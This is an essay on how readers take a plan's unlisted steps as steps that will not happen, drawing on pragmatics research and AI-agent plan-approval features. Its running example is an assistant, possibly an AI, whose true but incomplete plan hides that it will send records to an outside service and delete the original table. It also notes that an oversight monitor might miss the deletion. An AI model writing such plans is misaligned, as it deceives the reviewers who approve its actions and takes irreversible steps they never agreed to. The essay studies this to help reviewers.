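# Implied completeness: how readers take steps a plan does not list as steps that will not happen

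## How a list of steps conveys more than it states

Implied completeness is the impression a list of steps gives that nothing else important will happen. A surgeon who describes tomorrow's operation in four stages leaves the patient believing that there is no fifth, though the surgeon never said so. People often rely on such impressions, and they are usually right to. But if the list leaves out something important that then happens, the reader has a false belief even though everything in the list was true. The subject belongs to pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. It has recently become important in computing too, because AI systems now often submit a plan to a person before they act.

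Suppose a company asks an assistant, who might be an employee or an AI system, to move its customer records to a new database. Before starting, the assistant sends a manager this plan:

1. Copy the customer table to the new database.
2. Check that the copy is correct.
3. Point the application at the new database.
4. Report when done.

The assistant is the plan author, and the manager, who can approve the plan or reject it, is the reviewer. The reviewer finds the four lines sensible and approves them. Carrying out the plan will also involve four things that the assistant did not list:

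- (a) The assistant logs in to both databases.
- (b) The application goes offline for ten minutes during step 3.
- (c) The assistant sends a sample of the customer records to an outside checking service.
- (d) The assistant deletes the old table.

All four listed steps are accurate. The assistant copies the table, checks the copy using an outside service as part of the check, points the application at the new database, and reports at the end, perhaps a minute after deleting the old table. But the reviewer assumes that the customer records never left the company, and that the old table will still be there if the copy turns out to be faulty next week. Both assumptions are false. The second may be more harmful, since a reviewer who expects to have the original as a fallback will approve a step as vague as "check that the copy is correct".

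The plan omits steps (c) and (d) in different ways. The deletion is a separate step that belongs somewhere between 3 and 4. Using the outside service is part of step 2, where the assistant named the task but not the method. The reviewer assumed an ordinary method, probably some comparison of the two tables on the company's own machines. Of the other two omissions, nobody minds the logins, and whether anyone minds ten minutes offline depends on the company and the time of day.

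### Saying and implicating

Most later work on this gap between words and message starts from lectures that the philosopher H. P. Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines two people talking about a friend who has taken a job in a bank. One asks how he is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but has also suggested something more, perhaps that he is the sort of person a bank would tempt. Grice calls something a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature, and hearers work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperative.

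Grice points out that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false, as in the database plan. The entry *Implicature* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan concludes that she isn't going. If Barb does have to work but intends to go anyway, she may be guilty of misleading Alan, though not of lying to him. An assistant that knew about the deletion when it wrote the plan is in roughly the same position, though how much blame it deserves is a separate question.

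Alan's conclusion rests on what Grice called the cooperative principle, the assumption that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its shared purpose requires at that point. Grice grouped more specific expectations, or maxims, under four headings. The maxims of Quantity are to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The maxims of Quality are not to say what one believes is false or lacks evidence for. The maxim of Relation is to be relevant. The maxims of Manner, which concern how things are said, are to avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

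Grice thought these expectations applied to joint activity in general, not only to talk. If someone is helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect to be handed four, not two or six. The reviewer treats the plan the same way, and infers from a competent helper's list of four steps that the migration takes four. Grice stated his maxims for the exchange of information and added that the scheme needed widening to cover talk meant to influence or direct what other people do. A plan sent for approval is meant both to inform and to influence, so "as much as the exchange requires" has a fairly definite meaning here: whatever the reviewer needs in order to decide. The plan should therefore mention the deletion but can skip the logins.

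Each line of the assistant's plan was true and relevant, and the whole was brief and in order. The plan failed only Grice's maxim of Quantity, and the reviewer could not see that failure. Grice distinguished this kind of quiet violation, which he thought "liable to mislead", from several open ways of failing a maxim. A speaker can opt out, for instance by saying that their lips are sealed, or can flout a maxim so blatantly that the failure itself conveys the message. Grice's example of flouting is a professor who recommends a student for a philosophy post by writing only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader knows that the professor could say more and that the situation requires more, and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

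That letter conveys more than it states because anyone can see how short it is. But four steps is a reasonable length for a database migration, so the reviewer doesn't notice a gap or ask why the assistant stopped there.

### From "some" to lists

Linguists have studied scalar implicature more than any other kind of Quantity inference. In a scalar implicature, hearers infer from a speaker's use of a weaker statement that a stronger one is false. For example, hearers normally conclude from "Some athletes smoke" that not all athletes do, although the speaker could add "indeed, all do" without contradiction. They draw this conclusion because a cooperative speaker would have used the more informative "all" if all athletes smoked. The name comes from the idea that "some" and "all" sit on a scale of strength.

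The same pattern applies to lists. A longer version of the assistant's plan might add "delete the old table" before the report. The longer plan is stronger, because if all its steps happen, so do all the steps in the shorter plan, but not vice versa. An author who intended the deletion could have added it in one line. The assistant didn't, so the reviewer concludes that the old table stays. Implied completeness arises when readers draw the same conclusion about every important step the plan could have listed but didn't.

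Grice distinguished implicatures that depend on a special occasion, as the one in the remark about prison does, from generalized implicatures, which go with a form of words almost wherever people use it. A numbered list under the word "plan" seems to carry the generalized kind, since readers need no unusual context to take it as the whole plan. Grice also observed that this kind of implicature usually survives rewording. If the assistant had written "I'll copy the table, check it, switch the application over and let you know", the reviewer would probably have formed the same belief about the old table.

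The comparison with "some" inherits a weakness from the original inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "Some athletes smoke regularly" and "Several athletes smoke" are also stronger than "Some athletes smoke", yet saying "Some athletes smoke" does not imply that either is false. The reasoning that leads from "some" to "not all" would also lead to "not several", which is wrong. Critics of Grice take this as evidence that the maxims do not explain the inferences credited to them.

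The difficulty is worse with lists. "Some" has one obvious stronger alternative, "all", while a four-step plan has an unlimited number of longer alternatives, including one that adds "log in to both databases". If leaving out the deletion conveys that there will be no deletion, then by the same argument leaving out the logins conveys that there will be no logins. No reviewer believes that, because copying a table between two databases requires access to both. So the quantity maxim alone does not settle which omissions count as denials, and the reviewer also needs some knowledge of databases. For the same reason, the definition of implied completeness has to include the words "of importance".

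### Three things silence can convey

Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, offers a more cautious starting point. When a speaker conspicuously does not say something, this at first conveys only that the speaker lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. The hearer then has to work out the likely reason. Sometimes the likeliest reason is that the unsaid thing is false. When someone says "Prayer is permitted here," hearers conclude that it isn't required. But when a nurse walks into a waiting room and tells a patient, "You can come in now," the patient understands that they have to come in. Politeness is enough to explain why the nurse didn't say so, since "you have to" might have sounded pushy.

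The omissions in the database plan divide in a similar way. The plan mentions neither deleting the old table nor logging in, but the reviewer assumes that the assistant will log in and won't delete the table. The assistant leaves out the logins because listing them would be tedious, just as politeness explains the nurse's omission. Nothing in the plan distinguishes the two omissions, so the reviewer relies on knowing that every migration involves logging in and that many leave the old table alone. A reviewer who believed that people always delete the old table after a migration would assume that the assistant would delete it too.

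Silence can also convey nothing about a step, for example when the author does not know about it. Suppose the assistant has no idea that redirecting the application forces a slow restart. Its silence on the ten minutes offline then reflects no judgement about downtime, and a reviewer who takes it as a promise of uninterrupted service is mistaken. Readers can sometimes detect ignorance. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives, hoping to visit. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France," which conveys that they don't know the town. The listener can tell because the answer is visibly vaguer than the question. A plan with no line about downtime gives no such clue, because an author who has confirmed that the application will stay up would write the same four lines as one who never thought about it.

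In other cases, the reader never thinks of the missing step. Swanson ties many of these implicatures to expectation: people infer something from silence when they expected an apology or an objection and none came. A reviewer who has never heard of outside checking services does not expect a plan to mention one and learns nothing from its absence. The reviewer already assumed that customer records stay in the company, and the plan did not change that assumption. The general impression that nothing else important will happen does cover the outside service, but only weakly, since the reviewer has not considered the possibility. A privacy officer reading the same plan might well look for any transfer of data and, finding none listed, conclude that none will happen.

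There is some dispute about whether "implicature" is strictly the right word for what people convey by leaving something out. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence reconsidered*, separates literal silence, where a person does not speak, from silence by omission, where a person speaks but leaves out a particular thing. Plans involve the second kind. Grice defined implicature as something a speaker does in or by saying something, and on that definition the implicature belongs to the four lines the assistant wrote. Swanson grants that omissions may not fit the letter of Grice's account, but argues that leaving things out is as purposeful and as open to rational interpretation as talking. For a reviewer, the choice mainly affects how they read a plan. Asking about each omission is the safer habit, and it produces different answers for the logins and the deletion, while asking what the list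 as a whole conveys produces one answer.

### Plans that people approve before an AI system acts

This kind of reading is now routine for people who use AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises users of the company's coding agent to have it plan first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. With xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent drafts a plan and the user approves it, comments on it or sends it back before the agent may use its editing tools. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a similar arrangement for an agent that, much like the assistant in the example, can change both the structure and the contents of a database. Outside office software, *Osprey* (2025), a framework for agents in safety-critical control systems such as particle accelerators, lets operators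 approve, edit or reject individual steps before the agent carries out any of them, but only if those steps appear in the plan.

How much the plan matters depends on what approving it allows the agent to do. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code lists several ways to approve a plan. A user can approve it and then review each edit, or approve it and let the agent proceed without routine prompts. In the second case, a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the request or target infrastructure it does not recognize. That model might well stop the transfer to an outside checking service, but it seems less certain to stop the deletion of a table in a database the user had asked the agent to work on. Under this option, the plan may be the last thing the user looks at before the work is finished.

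*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding system in which a separate planning agent writes the plan and the main agent starts on the steps as soon as the user approves. The main agent has full access to its tools throughout, including the ability to run commands. The plans are much more detailed than the assistant's four lines, with seven sections: the goal, the context, files to modify, new files to create, implementation steps, criteria for verifying the result, and risks. No section lists files to delete.

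## Deriving "will not happen" from "not mentioned"

A manager who sees no line about deletion and concludes that the old table will survive has made several moves at once. Written out for step (d), they go like this:

1. The assistant could have added "delete the old table" to the plan, at the cost of one line.
2. The line would have been relevant, because the manager cares whether the original survives, and it would have made the plan more informative.
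3. A cooperative author in a position to write such a line would have written it.
4. So the assistant was not in a position to write it: it did not believe that it would delete the table.
5. The assistant knows what it is going to do.
6. So it believes that it will not delete the table and, since it knows, it will not.

Move 4 reaches a weak conclusion, "not K(d)", and move 6 reaches a strong one, "K(not d)", where K stands for "it is certain that" and d for the deletion. The weak conclusion is compatible with an assistant that hasn't yet decided what to do with the old table. Sauerland (2004), in *Scalar implicatures in complex sentences*, calls the two conclusions the primary and the secondary implicature. Linguists call the step from the weak conclusion to the strong one the epistemic step. Gerald Gazdar's influential 1979 account derived the strong conclusion directly. Scott Soames and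 Laurence Horn objected that Grice's maxims support only the weak one, and Sauerland builds on their objection.

The epistemic step needs move 5, the competence assumption, in which the reader assumes the author knows whether each unmentioned step will happen. Schulz and van Rooij (2005), in *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, suggest why people assume this by default. It makes little sense to ask someone a question unless you think they know the answer, and a manager who asks for a plan presumably thinks the author does. An author can withdraw the assumption. Schulz and van Rooij report that when speakers begin with "as far as I know", the hearer concludes only that they have said everything they know. If a plan opened that way, the manager could draw only the weak conclusion about each missing step.

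The assumption is more plausible for some steps than for others. The assistant decides whether to delete the table, but it may not know about the ten minutes offline. If the assistant knew about the deletion when it wrote the plan, the reasoning fails earlier, at move 3, because the assistant could have written the line and didn't.

### The smallest situation that fits the list

The six moves deal with one missing step, but a reviewer draws the conclusion about all the missing steps at once. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof gave a formal account of this kind of inference for answers to questions in 1984. Ann asks who passed the examination, Bob replies "John and Mary", and Ann concludes that nobody else did. On their account, Ann takes the set of people who passed to be the smallest set that makes Bob's answer true. Linguists call this the exhaustive reading, and the rule that produces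 it an exhaustivity operator. Schulz and van Rooij describe the hearer as treating the absence of information as negation.

A few years earlier, the computer scientist John McCarthy had arrived at nearly the same rule from a different problem. He wanted to formalize common-sense prediction. Anyone predicting that a computer thrown from a window will smash on the street below would, in classical logic, have to add that gravity will keep working, that the computer will not grow wings, and so on without end. McCarthy's solution, predicate circumscription, adds a single assumption, that nothing is abnormal except what the premises say is abnormal. Schulz and van Rooij build on the close match between the two rules, which Johan van Benthem had pointed out in 1989. They define the exhaustive reading of an answer A to a question about a property P as

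$$\mathrm{exh}(A,P)=\{\,w \in A : \text{there is no } v \in A \text{ with } v <_P w\,\}$$

Here A is the set of situations in which the answer is true, and v <_P w means that v and w differ only in that some things with property P in w lack it in v. The reader keeps a situation only if no smaller one also fits the answer.

For the database plan, P is "will happen in the migration". The four possible extras are the logins (a), the ten minutes offline (b), the outside checking service (c) and the deletion (d). Each may or may not happen, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 situations are compatible with the four listed steps. The situation with no extras is smaller than each of the other 15, so the exhaustive reading keeps only that one. In the migration the assistant is about to run, however, all four extras will happen.

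This reading is too strong because it implies that the logins will not happen. But in eight of the 16 situations, the assistant copies a table between two databases without logging in to them, which the manager knows is impossible. Without those eight, the smallest remaining situation contains the logins and nothing else. A manager who also knew that redirecting this application always forces a restart would have only four situations left, and would expect the ten minutes offline too. Schulz and van Rooij need to exclude impossible situations in the same way for "John and Mary": if the two passed as a pair, then each of them passed, so no possible situation contains only the pair. They leave open how much background knowledge can be used to exclude situations. Excluding impossible situations would not help with a step that is usual but not necessary, such as making a backup first, which the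 definition treats as a step that will not happen.

Schulz and van Rooij also formalize the weak conclusion, by comparing what the author might know instead of what might happen. They represent an author's knowledge as the set of situations the author has not ruled out. Sixteen situations give 65,535 non-empty sets. The weak conclusion keeps the 32,768 sets, about half, in which the author still thinks it possible that none of the four extras will happen. The competence assumption then keeps only the smallest of these, in which the author has ruled out everything except the bare list. These counts don't measure how likely each set is, but they give an idea of how much of the strong conclusion comes from assuming that the author knows. For simple answers given without background information, Schulz and van Rooij show that this two-stage procedure supports the same conclusions about the world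 as the definition above.

### A step that contains "or"

Suppose the plan also had the line "archive or remove the old logs". If the manager applied the six moves to it mechanically, they would reach a contradiction. "Archive the old logs" is more informative than that line, so the manager would infer that the assistant will not archive them. "Remove the old logs" is also more informative, so the manager would infer that the assistant will not remove them either. But the assistant wrote that it would do one or the other.

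Sauerland's solution relies on the difference between the weak and the strong conclusions. The weak ones cause no trouble: it is not certain that the assistant will archive the logs, and not certain that it will remove them. Together with the line itself, these entail that each is possible. Sauerland then allows a strong conclusion only where it is consistent with the line and all the weak conclusions. "It will certainly not archive them" fails that test, and so does "it will certainly not remove them", while "it will certainly not do both" passes. Schulz and van Rooij get the same result by taking the author to be as competent as possible, given that the author is also being cooperative. An author who knew which it would be, and was cooperative, would have said so. In a plan, the natural explanation is that the assistant hasn't decided, so a manager who approves the line has approved either.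 (Whether archiving logs already involves removing them from the server is a separate ambiguity, and a nasty one.)

Danny Fox proposed a rule in 2007 that reaches the same result without mentioning anybody's beliefs. The reader finds the largest groups of alternatives that they can deny together without contradicting the sentence, then denies only the alternatives that are in all of those groups. Fox calls these alternatives innocently excludable. The sentence about the logs has three alternatives: "archive", "remove" and "archive and remove". One group is "archive" and "archive and remove", and the other is "remove" and "archive and remove". Only "archive and remove" is in both, so the reader denies only that. In the original four-line plan, the reader can deny the outside service and the deletion together without contradiction, and so denies both. *Free choice, simplification, and Innocent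 Inclusion* revised Fox's rule in 2020 so that the reader also affirms the alternatives that they can safely affirm. This helps to explain why people take "you may archive or remove the logs" as permission to do either.

### Why the reader denies the deletion and not its opposite

The argument so far has a gap. Adding "delete the old table" would make the plan more informative, but so would adding "keep the old table". If the assistant was going to keep the table, it could have said so in one line, and the manager would have wanted to know. By moves 1 to 4, the assistant did not believe that it would keep the table or that it would delete it, so the reader can only conclude that the assistant is undecided. Fox's rule does not close the gap. Any group that contains "delete" leaves out "keep" and vice versa, so the rule negates neither.

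Linguists call this the symmetry problem, which *Symmetry resolution and blocking* (Schwarz and Wagner, 2024) traces to a 1972 observation by Anthony Kroch. It also arises for "some". "Some players responded" suggests that not all did, even though the speaker also didn't say "some but not all". The leading solution, from Roni Katzir and later Fox and Katzir, excludes any alternative that is grammatically more complex than the sentence the speaker used. This excludes "Not all players responded", which has one more word than "Some players responded", but keeps "All players responded", which is no more complex.

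That filter doesn't help with the plan, because "keep the old table" is as long as "delete the old table". Schwarz and Wagner argue that it fails more widely. Someone told "To get a cookie, you must first eat an apple" can naturally object that they thought they also had to stay off their phone for an hour. The objection makes sense only if the instruction conveyed that there was no such ban, yet the ban is more complicated to state than the apple requirement. Schwarz and Wagner propose instead that hearers cannot strengthen a sentence into a meaning that an equally simple sentence would express directly. "Some players responded" cannot come to mean that all did, because the speaker could have said "All players responded", which is just as short.

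Their rule does not break the tie in the database plan either. Saying that the table will be removed and saying that it will stay each take a fifth line, so neither addition is shorter than the other. The tie has to be broken by context. Katzir and Fox assume that context cannot resolve symmetry, but a later article, *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives*, argues that it can. *Revisiting the role of structural complexity in symmetry breaking* proposes that similarity to the original sentence, not simplicity, breaks such ties, but it is hard to see how that would separate two short commands about the same table.

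The deciding factor is most likely that a plan answers the question of what the assistant will do, and keeping a table is not something the assistant does. If the manager had instead asked which tables would be kept, and the assistant had listed three others, not mentioning the old table would suggest that it would be deleted. Westera (2022), in *Attentional Pragmatics*, defends the principle behind this. Many theories assume that if a statement is relevant, its negation is equally relevant. Westera replies that speakers can have good reasons to address the two separately, not least because people use positive and negative information for different purposes. The calculation with 16 situations gave a clean result because the definition minimizes what happens, not what fails to happen. Schulz and van Rooij admit that they have no convincing reason for ignoring what speakers know about the negative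 cases.

### Reasoning about the author, or a silent "only"

Gennaro Chierchia, Fox and Benjamin Spector hold that the exhaustive reading comes from grammar rather than from reasoning about an author's beliefs and aims. On their view, a sentence can contain an unpronounced operator, usually written O, that works much like the word "only". It adds to the sentence's ordinary meaning that every relevant stronger alternative is false. The database plan would then mean something like "I will only do these four things".

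The main evidence for a silent "only" comes from sentences inside other sentences. Suppose the manager had written in advance, "If your plan is to copy the table and check it, go ahead without asking me." An assistant that planned to copy the table, check it and delete the original would surely be wrong to rely on this. Yet the manager has not claimed that the plan is anything, so the reader cannot be reasoning about why the manager didn't make a stronger claim. The grammatical account can put a silent "only" after "if". A Gricean can reply that "your plan" already means the whole plan, or that the reader has narrowed the meaning of the words, as people do when they stress them. Van Tiel's *Approaches to scalar inferences*, a forthcoming handbook chapter, discusses a standard example of such narrowing, a menu on which salad or dessert costs $20 but both carry a surcharge. Readers take "or"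 to exclude both only when it is stressed and explicitly contrasted with "both".

Experiments have not settled the argument. Geurts and Pouscoulous (2009), in *Embedded implicatures?!?*, reported evidence against the prediction that such readings arise freely inside larger sentences, while Chemla and Spector, in *Experimental detection of embedded implicatures*, argued for the other side. Van Tiel judges that the evidence still favors a broadly Gricean explanation. One reason is that people can take these inferences back without contradiction. Van Tiel concedes that this isn't decisive, because a speaker can also rule out one reading of an ambiguous sentence, and a sentence that may or may not contain a silent "only" is ambiguous. A second reason is that a silent "only" produces the strong conclusion directly. *Free choice for all* makes this point about exhaustivity operators in general,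 because they build in the assumption that the speaker is well informed and cannot produce the weak conclusion. Supporters of the grammatical account accept this and use Gricean reasoning to explain inferences about ignorance. Sauerland (2004), in *On embedded implicatures*, combines the two approaches, using Gricean reasoning for the implicatures of whole utterances and a special operator for embedded ones.

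In *Cancelling the Maxim of Quantity* (2014), Fox objects to the Gricean account using cases where speakers openly withhold information. When the organizer of a treasure hunt says that the prize is in the attic or the garden, players still assume that the organizer knows which. Hints like this still receive exhaustive readings, which Fox treats as a reason to doubt that the quantity maxim produces them. If the readings depended on assuming that the author has told readers all they need, they should disappear when the author is openly holding something back.

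Westera offers a third account, which keeps the reasoning about speakers but changes move 3. Speakers should mention every relevant thing they consider possible, as well as assert every relevant thing they believe. An assistant that thought it might delete the table should therefore have mentioned the deletion. Since it didn't, it does not consider the deletion possible, so it believes the table will stay. This makes move 5 unnecessary. It also explains the line about the logs, because an assistant that says "archive or remove" mentions both options and so rules out neither. The account covers questions too, even though they make no assertions. An assistant that asks "Should I archive the old logs or remove them?" suggests that there is no third choice, and a manager who answers without thinking of one may be choosing between two bad options.

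Westera's version requires more of plan authors than Grice's does, because they must also mention important things that only might happen. That seems reasonable for a plan sent for approval. But the reader can still draw conclusions only about what the author believes, and this gives no assurance about a restart the author never thought of.

The dispute affects whether the assistant's plan counts as misleading or false. On Grice's account and on Westera's, its four lines were true and the plan was misleading, as Barb's answer about having to work would be. On the grammatical account, as Chemla and Spector explain, the inference reduces to ordinary entailment, so a plan containing a silent "only" states that nothing else important will happen. That statement is false if the assistant deletes the table. The assistant could reply that it meant the plan without "only", but the manager almost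 certainly read it with "only". Everyday talk gives some support to calling the plan false. Schwarz and Wagner, who take no side in this dispute, note that one can answer "Some players responded" with "No, all of them did!", as if the speaker had claimed that some did not. On the Gricean account, a company that only forbids its assistants to make false statements would have no rule against the four-line plan.

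## The question a plan answers and its level of detail

The manager assumed that a line about deleting the old table would have been relevant. Grice told speakers to be relevant but didn't specify what they should be relevant to. Many linguists now say that a statement should be relevant to the question under discussion, an idea that comes largely from Craige Roberts. This is the question, spoken or not, that listeners take the statement to answer. Each question has a set of possible answers, and listeners infer that an unmentioned alternative is false only if it would also have helped to answer the question.

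In an example from Stephen Levinson, someone asks about a group of suspects, "Is there any evidence against them?" and hears, "Some of their identity documents are forgeries." The listener doesn't conclude that the other documents are genuine, because one forgery is already evidence and "all of them" would not have answered the question any better. Similarly, if the manager had asked, "Is there a way to do this without buying new software?", the assistant might have replied with the same four-line database plan. The manager would have learned that there is a way, but very little about what happens to the old table.

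Ronai and Xiang (2020), in *Pragmatic inferences are QUD-sensitive* (QUD is short for question under discussion), describe an earlier experiment by Zondervan and colleagues on the sentence "Some pizzas were delivered". When it answered "Were some pizzas delivered?", participants took it to mean "not all" 7% of the time, compared with 43% when it answered "Were all pizzas delivered?"

In an experiment by Ronai and Xiang, 90 people judged exchanges between Anne, who can't see a picture, and Bob, who can. In the critical trials, Bob says "Some of the shapes are blue" about a picture of five blue shapes. Participants who call this a bad answer have read "some" as "not all". The reported coefficients correspond to rejection rates of about 49% when Anne asked whether any shapes were blue, 62% when she asked what color they were, and 74% when she asked whether all of them were blue. Ronai and Xiang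 found a similar pattern for "It is the square that is blue", said of a picture with two blue shapes. This case is closer to leaving an item off a list. About 58% rejected the sentence after the "any" question and 87% after "Are both shapes blue?"

The question also affected speed. After the "any" question, participants who rejected Bob's "some" took about 0.4 seconds longer than they took to reject a plainly false answer, but after the "all" question there was no delay. So a reviewer who has asked for everything probably draws the inference quickly as well as often, and may not notice doing so.

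Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, tested something even closer to a missing step. Mary listens through headphones to the sounds that three buttons make and says, "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants were asked whether the orange button also plays a dog barking. When Mary was answering "Which of these buttons will play a dog sound?", 65% of responses were "no" and the rest were "can't tell". When she was answering "What will happen if I press the blue button?", only 22% were "no". Earlier studies of such "if" sentences disagreed about whether the question matters. Evcen and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that some of the studies that found little or no effect gave participants harder judgments to make.

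### One example or the full list

People who ask "Where can I get coffee?" are usually happy with the name of one café nearby, while people who ask "Who came to the party?" usually want everyone. Linguists call these the mention-some and mention-all readings of a question. A mention-some answer does not rule out what it omits, so someone who names one café does not suggest that the town has no others. Implied completeness therefore depends on the reviewer taking the plan as a mention-all answer.

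The same question can call for a complete answer or a partial one. A judge who asks "Who came by car?" wants every name, while a party guest who needs a lift home wants one or two. The example comes from *Exhaustivity in single bare wh-questions* by Fekete, Schulz and Ruigendijk, who studied how German adults rate incomplete answers. In the larger of their two experiments, 307 people saw drawings of a family of six in a garden, with four of them doing the same thing, such as fishing. They then rated a pupil's answer to a teacher from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good).

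| The teacher's question or request | All four named | Three named | One named |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is fishing?" | 5.9 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| "Who all is fishing?" (German *wer alles*) | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| "Name some people who are fishing" | 5.7 | 5.3 | 2.8 |

When an answer named three people, its score after the plain "who" question was much closer to its score after "who all" than after "name some people". Fekete and colleagues conclude that "who" asks for the full list as part of its meaning. But a single name scored clearly higher after "who" than after "who all", and they concede that some participants may have read "who" as mention-some. About 20% of participants consistently accepted a single name in answer to "who", while half consistently rejected it. Two managers could likewise send an assistant the same request and differ about how much of an answer it calls for. Unlike the raters,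 who could see the fourth person fishing, a reviewer has only the list.

Theorists have mostly treated mention-all as the default reading. Moyer and Degen tested this in *Who thinks wh-questions are exhaustive?*, using 995 questions from recorded conversations. Their 660 participants read questions with the ten preceding lines of dialogue and divided 100 points among paraphrases: the speaker wanted to know about *a* place, *every* place, *the* place, or something else. Overall, participants did not favor "every". They gave most of the weight to "the", because many questions, such as "Where do you live?", have just one answer. They leaned toward the full list for "what" questions and toward a single example for "how", "why" and "when" questions. The preference for "what" was slight, with an average weight of about 0.26 on "every" and 0.22 on "a", and it reversed in questions with a modal verb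 such as "can". Since "will" is often counted as a modal too, the study gives only weak support for hearing "What will you do?" as a request for everything.

Moyer and Syrett, in *(Non-)exhaustivity in embedded questions*, varied the asker's goals. Some theorists had claimed that grammar rules out a mention-some reading for questions like "who came to the party", which contain neither a modal nor an infinitive. In the first experiment, 232 students accepted incomplete answers to such questions more than half the time. In the second, with 318 people recruited online, each story had an asker, a ranked list of places and several people offering answers, and participants chose which of those people knew the answer. In a low-stakes story, a newcomer to Minneapolis wants to try local coffee shops, while in a high-stakes one, a supervisor needs to know which restaurants bought contaminated oysters.

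Participants preferred the single top place to the full list when the stakes were low, and the full list when the stakes were high. But even in the high-stakes stories, they accepted the top two places about as readily as the full list. In the oyster story, the top two restaurants had bought 18 of the 26 contaminated crates, so an inspector who named only those two would miss eight crates. People seem fairly willing to accept an answer that covers only the largest items. That could cause problems in a plan, where the step that takes the most effort (copying the table) may not be the one that does the damage.

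Xiang (2021) argues in *Relativized Exhaustivity* that mention-some readings depend mainly on the grammar of the question. If that is right, the wording of a manager's request matters more than Moyer and Syrett's results suggest, and the manager's purpose matters less.

### Three requests for the same four lines

Managers often don't ask a question. They write "move the customer records to the new database" and get a plan back, so they have to supply the question that the plan answers. People supply different questions. Ronai and Xiang showed 40 people pictures and answers, and had them guess the question behind each answer. For "Some of the shapes are blue", the two most common guesses were "What color are the shapes?" and "Are any of the shapes blue?", and neither made up half of the responses.

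If the manager reads the four lines as an answer to "What will you do?", every other action of any importance is relevant, so leaving out the deletion implies that it won't happen.

"How will you do it?" is a mention-some question about methods, because the manager wants only one, but a mention-all question within that method, because the manager wants the whole of it. Someone who asks the way to buried treasure likewise needs only one route, but needs every turning on it. The outside checking service is plainly relevant to this question, since it concerns how the assistant does step 2. The assistant has a slightly better excuse for omitting the deletion of the old table, because the records reach the new database whether or not anyone deletes it.

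If the question is "What are the main changes?", an omitted step may be one that won't happen or one the assistant considers minor. The manager can accept the second explanation for the logins. For the deletion, the manager will probably reject it, because a competent assistant would hardly call the loss of the original table minor, and will still conclude that the deletion won't happen. Either explanation is plausible for the ten minutes offline. The word "main" therefore excuses an omission only where author and reviewer agree about what is important.

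If the manager hasn't set the question a plan answers, a heading can. A list under "Key steps" answers a question about the main changes, while "Summary" suggests that a fuller version exists somewhere. The closest thing to a test of such headings is the German request to "name some people", where participants accepted three names out of four. They also accepted all four, so an author can safely put a complete list under "Key steps", but the reader then can't tell that it is complete.

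Numbering the steps probably makes a plan seem more complete. None of these experiments tested this, but consecutive numbers suggest that nothing happens between steps 3 and 4, which is when the assistant deletes the table. Under the heading "Key steps", though, the numbers cover only the key steps.

Writing "for example" in a plan should make readers less likely to assume that unlisted steps will not happen. In *Contextual, Lexical and Structural Factors Licensing Mention-Some Embedded Questions*, Moyer and Syrett suggest that people can use the phrase when asking a question to signal that an incomplete answer will do, though they did not test the idea. Similarly, an author who writes "for example, I'll copy the table" signals that the plan may not list every step, much as a lawyer does with "including but not limited to".

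"That's all" makes explicit what readers would mostly have inferred anyway. The German "who all" ratings suggest that such a marker may add little for a nearly complete list, since it lowered the score for three names out of four only from 4.3 to 4.0. The phrase has a larger effect on what the author has committed to. If an assistant ends its plan with "that's all" and then deletes the table, it has made a false statement on any theory of implicature. It could still defend its use of the outside service by pointing out that it said it would check the copy.

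### How fine the answer has to be

That defense depends on level of detail. Moyer and Syrett discuss an example from Jonathan Ginzburg. Mary steps off a plane, and a flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. She says "Helsinki," and she does know. Later she gets out of a taxi in front of her hotel, and the driver asks the same question. "Helsinki" is still true, but now it sounds as if she doesn't know. "Check that the copy is correct" is like Mary's answer. It is detailed enough for a manager who wonders whether the assistant will check the copy at all, but not for one who is responsible for the privacy of the records.

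Robert van Rooij's account of questions suggests how detailed a line in a plan needs to be. He treats the asker as someone with a decision to make. On his account, as Fekete and colleagues explain it, a mention-some answer, which gives only some of the true answers, is enough when all the true answers would be equally useful. By the same reasoning, a coarse line is enough when the reviewer would make the same decision however the author carried it out. A manager reviewing the line "check the copy" doesn't care whether the assistant compares row counts or computes checksums. The manager would care if the check sent customer records to another company, so the line should either name the method or rule out sending the records away, for instance with "check the copy on our own servers".

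Adding detail also changes what people infer from what is left out. In a second experiment, with 55 participants, Evcen and colleagues had someone ask Mary whether triangles or squares would play the sound of a dog barking. When she named only the shape ("the triangles"), participants concluded 92% of the time that the squares would not. When she gave more detail than the question required ("the blue square"), they concluded 84% of the time that the red square would not, although nobody had asked about colors. The researchers note that some participants may have silently replaced the question with a more specific one.

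Someone who adds detail to a plan should therefore expect readers to draw conclusions at that level of detail. If the assistant had written "check the copy by comparing row counts", the manager would have had much better reason to believe that no outside service was involved.

### Actions that a listed step might cover

An assistant accused of hiding something can reply that a listed step covered it. There are four main ways for that to be true.

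| Relation to the listed step | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part | The step is unfinished without it | Copying the last thousand rows, in step 1 |
| Means | The author does the step by doing it, and could have used another way | (c) Sending a sample to the outside service, in step 2 |
| Precondition | The step cannot begin without it | (a) Logging in, before step 1 |
| Side effect | Doing the step brings it about, but the step would be just as complete without it | (b) Ten minutes offline, in step 3 |

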